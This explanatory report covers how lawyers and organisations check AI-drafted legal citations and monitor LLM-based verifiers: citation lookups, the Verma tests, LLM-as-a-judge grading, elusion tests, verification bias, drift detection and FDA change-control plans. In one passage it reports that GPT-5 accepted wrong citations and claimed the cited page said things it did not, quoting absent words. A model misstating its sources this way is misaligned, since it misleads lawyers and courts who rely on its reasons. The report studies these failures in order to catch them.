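| Error | Best check | What the lawyer must still read |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Database lookup | Other databases, if the lookup finds no match |
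| The quotation is false | Text search of the opinion | The passage around the quotation |
| The case doesn't support the point | A language model can raise a warning but can't settle the question | The cited page, and enough of the opinion to understand it |
| A later decision has overruled the case | A citator, which tracks how later courts have treated each case | The later decision |
| The argument harms the client | None that works reliably | The whole brief, with knowledge of the client and the case |

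A lookup is close to decisive for the first error because it checks a single recorded fact. If the database has a case with that name at that citation, the case exists, and nobody has to choose a threshold. A missing record is weaker evidence, as explained earlier, but a second search usually resolves the doubt.

False quotations are almost as easy to detect once the software has the text of the opinion. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a court filing that correctly cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* but attributes to it a sentence about a "nondelegable" duty that isn't in the opinion, so a text search would find no match. The search has to allow for brackets and ellipses. Even an exact match can mislead, because the words may come from a dissent or from the court's summary of an argument it rejected.

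The check should also come after the last edit. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* reports that a judge ordered two partners at a Maryland law firm to explain inaccurate quotations in several briefs. The lawyers said that they had researched the cases in Westlaw but that an AI tool had introduced the errors when they used it to edit the text.

When a case has been overruled, the lawyer still has to read the later decision because it may reject only some of the earlier case's holdings. Commercial research services charge for their citators. Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, is building a free one and testing it against a benchmark made with more than 80 volunteer legal experts.

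### Whether the case supports the point

Deciding whether an opinion supports a particular sentence takes judgement, and lawyers can disagree about it. A verifier can therefore only estimate how doubtful the citation is, and that estimate needs a threshold.

Verma tested 14 configurations of language models on this task. He took genuine citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and changed some by substituting another case or changing only the page number. Each model received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion if the citation gave no page. It then answered yes or no and gave a reason.

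| | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Caught: case from an unrelated document | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Caught: another case cited in the same document | 74–93% | not tested |
| Caught: right case, wrong page | 37–61% | 52–83% |
| Genuine citations wrongly flagged | 4–44% | 5–52% |

The models seem to have recognised the topic without checking the point. In one example, a brief cites a case for the principle that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the page number so that it led to a passage about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something similar, quoting words that don't appear there. GPT-5 made a claim of this kind for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, so a lawyer can't rely on its reason without opening the page.

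When GPT-5 missed an incorrect page citation in a sentence containing a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search would have flagged most of these errors, so it makes sense to run one before using a language model to check the citation.

Verma's test measures only indirectly how well models detect misstated holdings. A brief may describe a case correctly but give the wrong page because of a clerical slip, or it may cite the right page and misstate the holding. Three legal analysts who checked a sample of the test's labels agreed with them 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the "wrong" pages probably did support the point, and the models may be slightly better than their scores indicate.

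A stricter prompt told the models to look for the quoted words on the cited page and not to accept a citation just because the topic matched. Every model caught more wrong pages but also flagged more genuine citations. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more likely to flag any citation, but no more selective. That conclusion fits some models better than others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations in a set of briefs lead to the wrong page. At the measured rates, with the stricter prompt Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about 12 more of them and wrongly flag 16 more genuine citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash would catch 8 more and wrongly flag 235 more, or about 29 false alarms for each extra error caught. The stricter prompt is worth using with Opus, although Opus would still miss 11 of the 50.

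There is less evidence about finished products. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announces Mellea-LRC, an open-source tool that extracts each case citation and checks whether the case is real and supports the text. It can process a document in about eight minutes. The team tested it on 26 public court filings that contained false citations. The announcement calls the tool accurate but doesn't give the share of false citations the tool caught or of genuine ones it wrongly flagged.

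Vendors make stronger claims. The founder of Clearbrief told The Daily Record that its citation checker follows fixed rules and so can't hallucinate. Even if the tool never invents text, it may still miss errors. The co-founder of CiteSentinel says his product flags cases and statutes that might not exist, and the company is still working on checking whether a case supports the point it is cited for. The Daily Record reports no test results for either product.

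### Judging a whole argument

A brief can cite every case correctly and still damage the client's position. Hicks reports that Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, tested AI-written briefs and found that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. To notice these mistakes, a reader has to know what the client wants and the arguments in the earlier filings.

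An experiment in Poland suggests that an automated grader may not recognise bad legal reasoning even when given the correct analysis. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the written exam for members of the National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates write a judgment on a set of facts and need 50 of 100 points to pass. The official examining committee marked the models' work, and so did GPT-4o, which was given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

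| Writer of the judgment | Total: committee | Total: GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions (of 30): committee | Use of legal provisions (of 30): GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three and GPT-4o passed all three. Raising GPT-4o's pass mark wouldn't fix this, because the model gave almost the same score to texts that the committee marked 29 points apart. The two agreed much more closely on style and language. The judgments looked professional, and even the committee found them convincing until it read them closely.

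Three texts and one older grader are too few to show how often this happens. None of the texts deserved to pass, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o would have scored a good judgment higher. The same researchers had more success with narrow formal questions. GPT-4.1 extracted details such as filing dates and fees from 101 cases with about 98% accuracy, and ordinary code could then check whether an appeal had met its deadline. This suggests leaving the formal checks mostly to software and the reasoning to a lawyer.

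### Why a pass does not discharge the duty

Since 15 June 2026, under *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (Supreme Court of Florida, 2026), anyone who signs a court filing, whether a lawyer or not, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". If any don't exist or are cited inaccurately, the court may impose sanctions, from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer a chance to respond.

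In another part of the rule, the signer vouches that there are good grounds for the document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new clause has no such qualification, so on a plain reading, a lawyer who files a made-up case has made a false representation even if a verifier passed the citation. The court might still be lenient if the lawyer ran a careful check, since the rule permits sanctions but doesn't require them.

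The amendment also ended local requirements that differed from court to court. Florida's 15th Judicial Circuit, for example, had required filers to name any generative AI program they used and certify that they had "independently reviewed and verified" the contents. Local courts can no longer impose such requirements, and the statewide duty is the same whatever tool the signer used.

Other rules focus on how the lawyer checks the work. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) studies such rules in New York. Judges there may adopt a model rule that requires anyone filing AI-assisted work to "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated material. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, which gives national guidance, the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers may check less where earlier tests of the tool give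 a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

Under that opinion, good test results could justify trusting a lookup to confirm that a case exists. Trusting a pass on whether the case supports the point is much harder to justify, because every model Verma tested missed at least 17% of wrong pages with its ordinary prompt. Williams argues that lawyers rarely have such test results, and that courts and bar associations ask for policies and training instead. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm had a written policy that required lawyers to verify AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed invented material.

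A citation checker also can't flag a case that a brief leaves out, so the lawyer has to find it through research. Williams cites a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings ignore binding appellate decisions.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in early sanctions cases often said they hadn't known AI could invent cases, or had thought of it as a legal database. A lawyer who assumes a verifier's pass covers everything in a citation would be making a similar mistake.

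Checking the other side's citations can be worthwhile too. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, which Verma discusses, a California appeals court sanctioned a lawyer for fabricated citations but wouldn't make him pay the opposing side, because its lawyers hadn't alerted the court to the fabrications.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the more time AI saves lawyers, the more they need to check its output by hand, so its net value to them is often negligible. His reasons are that AI doesn't know whether its statements are true, that it doesn't show how it reached them, and that lawyers have a strict duty not to mislead the court. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls the argument a hypothesis. A practitioner's critique in Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025),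 objects that the argument doesn't rest on new empirical evidence.

A calculation shows when the argument holds. Suppose a brief with 30 citations takes a lawyer 10 hours to write unaided, including the time spent reading the cases. With AI, prompting and editing take one hour, and checking each citation against the opinion takes 12 minutes. Three of the 30 citations do not support the point, and each takes half an hour to replace. The total is the time spent drafting, checking and replacing the bad citations that the checks find, as in the cost formula in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026). The third row of the table uses Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates on briefs in Verma's test, where it caught 83% of wrong pages and wrongly flagged 12% of genuine citations.

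| Way of working (invented example) | Hours | Bad citations left in |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft, no checking | 1 | 3 |
| AI draft, lawyer checks every citation | 1 + 6 + 1.5 = 8.5 | 0 |
| AI draft, lawyer checks only flagged citations | 1 + 1.1 + 1.2 = 3.3 | 0.5 |

With full checking, AI saves an hour and a half. If each citation took 15 minutes to check instead of 12, AI would save nothing, as Yuvaraj predicts. But checking time doesn't always rise with the time AI saves. It depends on the number of citations and how long each takes to read, so if the same brief took 20 hours to write unaided, AI would save 11.5 hours even with full checking. Yuvaraj's argument is strongest where most of the work is reading the sources, because the lawyer has to read them anyway. For low-stakes tasks, checking takes little effort (Law Journal Newsletters, 2026).

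According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, Yuvaraj also argues that automated checking doesn't remove the cost. In this example, a verifier would cut the total to about 3.3 hours, but half the briefs would go out with a bad citation. Reading the unflagged citations as well would take about nine hours for each further error found. That may be worthwhile, because a misstated case can lose a client the argument and damage the lawyer's standing with the court.

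### Thresholds in document review

Lawyers have more experience with thresholds in document review. In US litigation, each side can demand documents relevant to the dispute, which can mean searching hundreds of thousands of emails. Courts have accepted software for this since *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, which Decover's *How to Use AI for Document Review Without Getting Sanctioned* (2026) dates to 2012. In the traditional method, technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or not, and the software learns from the labels and ranks the rest by how likely they are to be relevant. The team then chooses a cut-off, reviews the documents above it and discards those below it.

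The main measure is recall, the share of relevant documents that the review finds. It is the same as sensitivity, but for relevant documents instead of errors. The two sides may agree on a target, such as 80%. To see whether the review has met it, reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents. This elusion test estimates elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

Suppose the team discards 100,000 documents, samples 1,500 of them and finds 15 that are relevant. Elusion is 15 / 1,500 = 1%, so the team has missed about 1,000 relevant documents. If the review found 9,000, then

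recall = 9,000 / (9,000 + 1,000) = 90%

The sample gives a 95% interval of about 560 to 1,640 missed documents, so recall could be anywhere from 85% to 94%. This supports a recall target of 80% but not one of 90%.

Low elusion doesn't guarantee high recall. If the review had found only 1,000 relevant documents, the same 1% elusion would mean a recall of 50%. A party that reports only elusion can therefore make a poor review look good, especially when few documents are relevant.

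The recall estimate also depends on which documents are sampled. Lawyers often use search terms to remove documents before the software ranks the rest. If search terms had removed another 200,000 documents in this example, and 0.5% of those were relevant, the review would have missed another 1,000 relevant documents and recall would be 82%. A sample of only the documents the software rejected wouldn't reveal this.

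Someone should also read the 15 relevant documents from the sample to see what the review is missing. If they are all copies of a routine notice, there may be no reason to continue. If one is an important email of a kind nobody searched for, the team should look for more like it even if recall is above the target. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026) also says that a fixed recall target doesn't define when a review is complete.

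These statistics partly apply to AI-written briefs. Williams argues that they don't, because document review deals with a fixed set of documents and a brief is a single piece of writing, but a firm can pool the citations from many briefs and sample the ones its verifier passed, much as in an elusion test. It can't use this method to find cases that its briefs should have cited and didn't, because there is no discarded pile to sample.

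### What language models change in document review

With a language model, lawyers describe what is relevant in a prompt instead of training the software on labelled documents. The model also produces a written explanation of each decision. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, warns that the review is no longer iterative once the prompt has run on the whole collection, so the team has to test and revise the prompt beforehand. As with other prompted verifiers, the prompt's wording partly sets the threshold. An elusion test still works because it depends only on which documents the team discarded, not on how the software chose them.

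How much the other side is entitled to see is less settled. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn narrowed the collection with 25 search strings, then used a language-model tool, Relativity aiR, to decide which documents to hand over. DLA Piper (2026) reports that people checked samples from each category the tool assigned. The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to run the tool on all the files and to disclose its elusion estimates and error rates.

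The judge refused both requests on 30 June 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that she applied the same disclosure duty as for older review software. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) reports that she treated the demand for figures as "discovery on discovery", which requires evidence of a specific deficiency. This requirement is difficult for the plaintiffs, because an elusion test is one of the main ways to find a deficiency.

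The ruling doesn't bind other courts, as ComplexDiscovery notes. Two days after the ruling, a court in the same district ordered a party to produce a sample, according to Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer*. The firm also suggests that the result in *Schulte* may have depended on what the two sides had already agreed. Some agreements require much more. The protocol quoted in TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* requires a "statistically sound methodology" to determine recall, and Twigger, who hosts a podcast on discovery rulings, describes one that requires each side to disclose its prompts. A party that wants to see recall and elusion figures should ask for them in the protocol, before the review begins.

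## Monitoring the verifier and changing its threshold

Once a verifier is in use, experts usually read only the items it flags. They soon learn its precision because they see every false alarm, but they learn nothing about its sensitivity because the errors it misses are in items nobody reads. Medical researchers call the resulting error in estimates of a test's accuracy *verification bias*.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example from economics, in which a language model labelled job postings as remote or not. The postings it labelled "remote" almost always were, but among the kinds of posting most likely to be remote, up to 26% of those without the label were remote too. A researcher who checked only a sample of the postings labelled "remote" would have missed these errors.

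### Sampling what the verifier passes

Experts can remedy this by reading a random sample of passed items, as lawyers do in elusion tests. In the invented example, the verifier passes 9,365 statements a month at the high threshold. Suppose experts read 300 of them and find 5 errors. That implies 9,365 × 5/300, or about 156 missed errors. The experts have also confirmed 350 errors among the flagged statements, so the estimated sensitivity is 350 / (350 + 156), or 69%.

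Without the weighting, the team would pool the 635 flags with the 300 sampled statements, count 350 errors flagged and 5 missed, and report a sensitivity of 99%, which is too high. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) measured this effect for software that finds patients with a given condition in health records. Across 162 scenarios, ignoring patients' different chances of review produced substantial bias, and accounting for them removed nearly all of it. The correction worked less well when the chance of review depended on the patient's true condition. A computer should therefore pick the sample at random. If experts pick the passed items that look suspicious, they will find more errors than a random sample would contain, and the verifier will seem worse than it is.

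Five errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval runs from about 50 to 360 missed errors, so the sensitivity could be between about 50% and 87%. If the team needs only a minimum, it can use the one-sided bounds in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), which here give a sensitivity of at least 52% with 95% confidence. Even if the team found no errors in 300 statements, the verifier could still be missing about 93 errors a month.

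Some organisations can collect larger samples. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe language models at Netflix that check short explanations of why the service recommends a title. During tests, people rate about 300 new explanations every week. In the invented example, 300 a week would mean 1,200 a month, and finding 20 errors among them would narrow the interval to between 59% and 79%.

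Experts overlook some errors, but this doesn't distort the estimated sensitivity if they overlook the same share among flagged and passed statements. If they catch 80% of errors in both groups, they count 280 among the flagged statements and about 125 among the passed ones, and the estimate is still 69%. If they read passed statements less carefully and catch only half of the errors there, the estimate rises to 78%. Mixing the sampled passed statements with the flagged ones, without labels, helps experts read both equally carefully.

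### Correcting the flag rate

Between samples, the team can estimate how many statements are wrong from the flag rate. Flags come from wrong statements that the verifier catches and correct ones that it wrongly flags:

flag rate = error rate × sensitivity + (1 − error rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the error rate gives the formula introduced earlier, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. With 635 flags in 10,000 statements,

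error rate = (0.0635 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0335 / 0.67 = 5%

The result is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an interval that includes their uncertainty. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, and writing f for the flag rate, e for the estimated error rate, s for sensitivity and t for specificity, the standard error is

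√[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − e)² × t(1 − t)/m₀ + e² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)

Here n is the number of statements the verifier has checked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of correct and wrong statements in the labelled set. With 1,000 randomly chosen labels (950 correct, 50 wrong), the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because each percentage point of false alarms adds 95 flags. If sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.1, the denominator would be 0.1, and any error in the numerator would grow tenfold.

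*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that other estimators make better use of the same labels. For yes/no verdicts, the most efficient one multiplies the share of statements flagged by the share of flagged statements that are wrong, then adds the share passed multiplied by the share of passed statements that are wrong. In the example this is 0.0635 × 0.55 + 0.9365 × 0.016, or again 5%.

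The drawback of the more efficient method is that those two shares depend on the base rate. The table shows the estimates each method would give from labels collected while 5% of statements were wrong.

| Method (invented example, 1,000 labels) | Margin now | Estimate if the true rate rises to 10% | Estimate if the rate stays at 5% but sensitivity falls to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the errors among the labels | ±1.4 points | 5% | 5% |
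| Rogan-Gladen | ±1.9 points | 10% | 3.5% |
| Weighted shares | ±1.1 points | 6.8% | 4.5% |

The weighted shares are the best choice when there are fresh labels every month. When the labels are old, only the Rogan-Gladen estimate follows a change in the base rate, and only if sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. If sensitivity has fallen, the estimate shows an improvement that hasn't happened.

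A weak verifier adds little whichever method the team uses. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, using a language model's verdicts on every pair of answers and human votes on a tenth of them. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with the efficient methods. Intervals based on the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide, so the language models' verdicts contributed almost nothing.

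The correction fails when a verifier flags nothing, as the coffee company's gate did, because the formula then gives an error rate of zero or below, whatever the true rate is. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that, for a gate that catches only about a fifth of defects, a flag rate of 10% could mean a true error rate anywhere from 29% to 56%. The exact rate depends on the gate's specificity, which they hadn't measured.

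### Using one calibration for two tools

If an organisation measures the verifier once and uses the same figures to correct the flag rates of two drafting tools, a tool with subtler errors can look more accurate than it is. Suppose both tools get 5% of statements wrong and the verifier wrongly flags 3% of correct statements from each, but it catches 70% of the old tool's errors and only 50% of the new tool's. The new tool's flag rate is 5.35%, which the old tool's figures convert to an estimated error rate of 3.5%. The organisation would wrongly conclude that the new tool makes 30% fewer errors.

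Fiedler found larger mistakes of this kind in the biology test described earlier. One of the two models was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but the judge's raw verdicts put it about 12 points behind. The shared correction increased the error, putting it 22 points behind with a 95% interval of 12 to 34. Because that interval excludes zero, the wrong ranking looked certain.

Fiedler advises calculating sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 separately for each tool, with an interval for the difference. A clear difference rules out a shared correction, but the lack of one isn't enough to justify it. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's performance on them didn't clearly differ, but the shared correction put one model about 6 points behind. Separate calibration did better in both subjects, although it exaggerated the true difference in biology.

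### A control chart and what it overlooks

A control chart plots a count over time between limits that it would rarely cross by chance. In the invented example, the verifier should flag 635 of 10,000 statements a month. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.0635 × 0.9365), or 24.4. The usual limits are three standard deviations above and below the expected count, at about 562 and 708. If nothing has changed, the count will cross a limit about once in 370 months.

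If sensitivity drops to 0.50, the expected monthly count falls to 535 and the chart raises an alarm in nearly nine months out of ten. A weekly chart would detect a collapse sooner but would often miss this smaller change. Its limits would be 122 and 195, and with an expected count of 134, the actual count would fall below the lower limit only about one week in six. These limits assume that statements are independent. If errors arrive in batches, the count will vary more, and the team should set the limits from the variation in past months.

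Some changes cancel each other out. The table assumes that experts dismiss exactly the false alarms and find every error in their monthly sample of 300 passed statements.

| What changed (invented example) | Flags | Flags dismissed | Errors in the sample, on average | Errors missed in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 635 | 45% | 4.8 | 150 |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.50 | 535 | 53% | 7.9 | 250 |
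| Base rate rises to 7.1% | 778 | 36% | 7.0 | 214 |
| Both of these | 635 | 44% | 11.4 | 356 |
| Specificity falls to 0.95 | 825 | 58% | 4.9 | 150 |

In the fourth row, the verifier misses more than twice as many errors as before, but the number of flags is the same and experts dismiss almost the same share of them. The team can see the change clearly only in the sample. If it investigates whenever experts find ten or more errors in the sample, it will notice this change in about 70% of months and have a false alarm about once in 40 months.

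The distribution of scores may also help detect a rise in missed errors. If the 206 extra missed errors all scored between the two thresholds, the number of statements in that band would rise from 1,715 to about 1,885, above its upper limit of about 1,828. If they scored as low as correct statements do, the rise would not be detectable from the scores.

### Has the verifier changed, or the work?

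A fall in flags can be a good sign. At Penda, the share of first verdicts that were red fell for clinicians who used the tool but hardly changed for colleagues in shadow mode. The model and the patients were much the same for both groups, so the clinicians who used the tool had probably changed how they worked or wrote their notes. Most organisations have no comparison group and need another way to find out why flags have fallen.

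*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a fixed set of human-labeled cases that the verifier re-scores at regular intervals. The cases never change, so a worse drafting tool can't affect the results. If the verifier's scores shift, the verifier itself has changed, perhaps because the vendor updated the model without notice.

Li also shows that frequent checks can mislead. A common practice is to test for a change after every new result and raise an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05. On data in which nothing changed, this raised a false alarm in 75% of runs.

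Li's method works like a series of bets that the verifier has changed. The stake starts at 1, grows when a score on a fixed case moves away from the original average in the direction of the bet, and shrinks when it moves the other way. If nothing has changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the team sets the alarm limit at 20, it can therefore check the stake after every case without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%. Betting on several measures at once requires a higher limit.

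In Li's tests, the method detected the replacement of Gemini 3.1 Pro by Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, quality seemed to fall, and the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. Li made these changes deliberately, so the results don't show how often vendors' updates cause problems in practice.

Fixed cases can't reveal a new kind of error. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term *judge drift* for a loss of agreement with people that can occur even when the judge stays the same, because users, policies or the mix of cases have changed. As described earlier, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged recent papers at a higher rate, which shows how much newer material can matter. So if the sample contains more missed errors but the verdicts on the fixed cases haven't changed, the cause is probably in the work being checked.

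Kong and colleagues treat a lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the drafting model has got worse. The share would also fall if the judge became stricter, so the team should rerun the fixed cases before concluding that the drafting model is the cause.

### When to start a review

| Trigger | First step |
|---|---|
| The flag count crosses a limit | Rerun the fixed cases |
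| The sample contains unusually many errors | Sort them by type and look for a pattern |
| The vendor updates or withdraws the model | Test the new version before using it |
| A new policy, drafting tool or group of clients | Label cases from the new work |
| A serious error reaches someone | Search the passed items for similar ones |
| Reviewing capacity or the cost of an error changes | Recalculate the threshold |

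A review shouldn't automatically lead to a new threshold. A rise from 5 errors in one month's sample to 8 in the next could easily be due to chance, and a team that adjusts the threshold each time will mostly be reacting to random variation.

The most useful evidence comes from the items that a change would affect. With the costs used earlier, lowering the threshold is worthwhile if more than 1.25% of the newly flagged statements would be wrong. In the invented example, 5.8% of the statements between the two thresholds are wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain about 12 errors, which is clearly enough to justify lowering the threshold. If the experts found only one error, the true share could be anywhere up to about 2.8%, either above or below 1.25%, so they should label more statements before anyone changes the threshold.

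### Testing a new version beside the old one

The verifier needs a new test whenever the model, prompt or software changes. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of cases and on a fresh set that reflects recent changes in the work. It also suggests measuring the share of cases on which the old and new versions reach different outcomes. Someone should read the cases where the outcomes differ, though a difference isn't in itself a fault.

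The team can then run the new version on live work, storing its verdicts while the old version still decides what experts see. The two versions may disagree on many statements even if they flag similar numbers, such as 635 in a month for the old version and 620 for the new one.

| Silent trial (invented example) | Statements | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions flag | 515 | 305 |
| Only the old version flags | 120 | 45 |
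| Only the new version flags | 105 | 60 |
| Neither flags | 9,260 | 90 |

Experts already review everything the old version flags, so the trial adds only 105 readings. In the trial, the new version catches 15 more errors with 15 fewer flags. But the difference between the 60 errors that only the new version caught and the 45 that only the old one caught could easily be due to chance (McNemar's test, p is about 0.17). The trial therefore gives little reason to switch, though it suggests that switching wouldn't do much harm, which is useful if the vendor is withdrawing the old model. The experts should also read the 45 errors that only the old version caught, in case they are all of one serious kind. Neither version catches the 90 errors in the last row, so random sampling of passed items has to continue during the trial.

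As with reworded prompts, the team should also run the old version twice, to see how many of the disagreements are just random variation.

Software can propose the new prompt, but a person should decide whether to use it. At Netflix, when the judges agree less often with people, software automatically revises the judges' criteria, and people then review the revisions. This review matters because automatic revision can make a judge worse. Kong and colleagues found that, for one of three criteria, every revision based only on whether verdicts matched people's labels made the judge catch fewer bad explanations, so the procedure kept essentially the original wording. Revision improved when the software also compared the judge's reasons with people's.

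Netflix adds its weekly ratings to the cases it uses for revision. An organisation that does the same should hold back some of the new ratings each time for the final test.

Whoever approves the change should have authority over the work, such as a clinical director or a partner in a law firm, and shouldn't be the person who wrote the new prompt. They need to see the sensitivity and specificity with their margins of error, the expected number of flags, and examples of errors that only the old version caught. They should also approve in advance the criteria for returning to the old version, such as ten or more errors in the first month's sample.

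Going back to an earlier version of the verifier is easy only if the team has kept the old prompt, settings and threshold together, and the vendor still offers the old model. If the vendor no longer offers it, the team needs another fallback, such as a lower threshold with more reviewers, or sending the affected class of items to experts. Going back also doesn't recheck statements that the faulty version has already passed. If the team stored a version number with each verdict, it can find those statements and check them again.

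### How regulators handle planned changes

Medical device law has a formal version of this procedure. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a device before it goes on sale, and a significant change can require another application. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), sets out an alternative for software that uses AI. The manufacturer describes future changes in a plan, and once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

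Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts of such a plan: the planned changes; the method for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their effects. For a verifier that checks prescriptions, the first part might allow the threshold to move anywhere between two tested settings. The second might require at least 90% sensitivity for dose errors on cases held back for testing, and the third might estimate how many more alerts clinicians would see.

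Other regulators may adopt similar rules. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has published guidance on such plans for software to harmonise requirements.

This kind of plan suits changes that the manufacturer controls. It is harder to write one for a verifier built on another company's language model, because the manufacturer can't describe an update it doesn't know about. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI describes several ways to monitor them after they go on sale (FDA, 2026). *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product. The discussion paper isn't policy, and the FDA set a deadline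 of 19 October 2026 for comments. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

Many verifiers fall outside these rules. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that the FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision-support software widened the range of tools that clinicians can use without the FDA treating them as devices. The agency also dropped its earlier discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions from the criteria. A hospital that uses an exempt tool can't rely on the FDA to review changes to it, but can still ask the vendor for a written plan with the same three parts and for notice before the underlying model changes.
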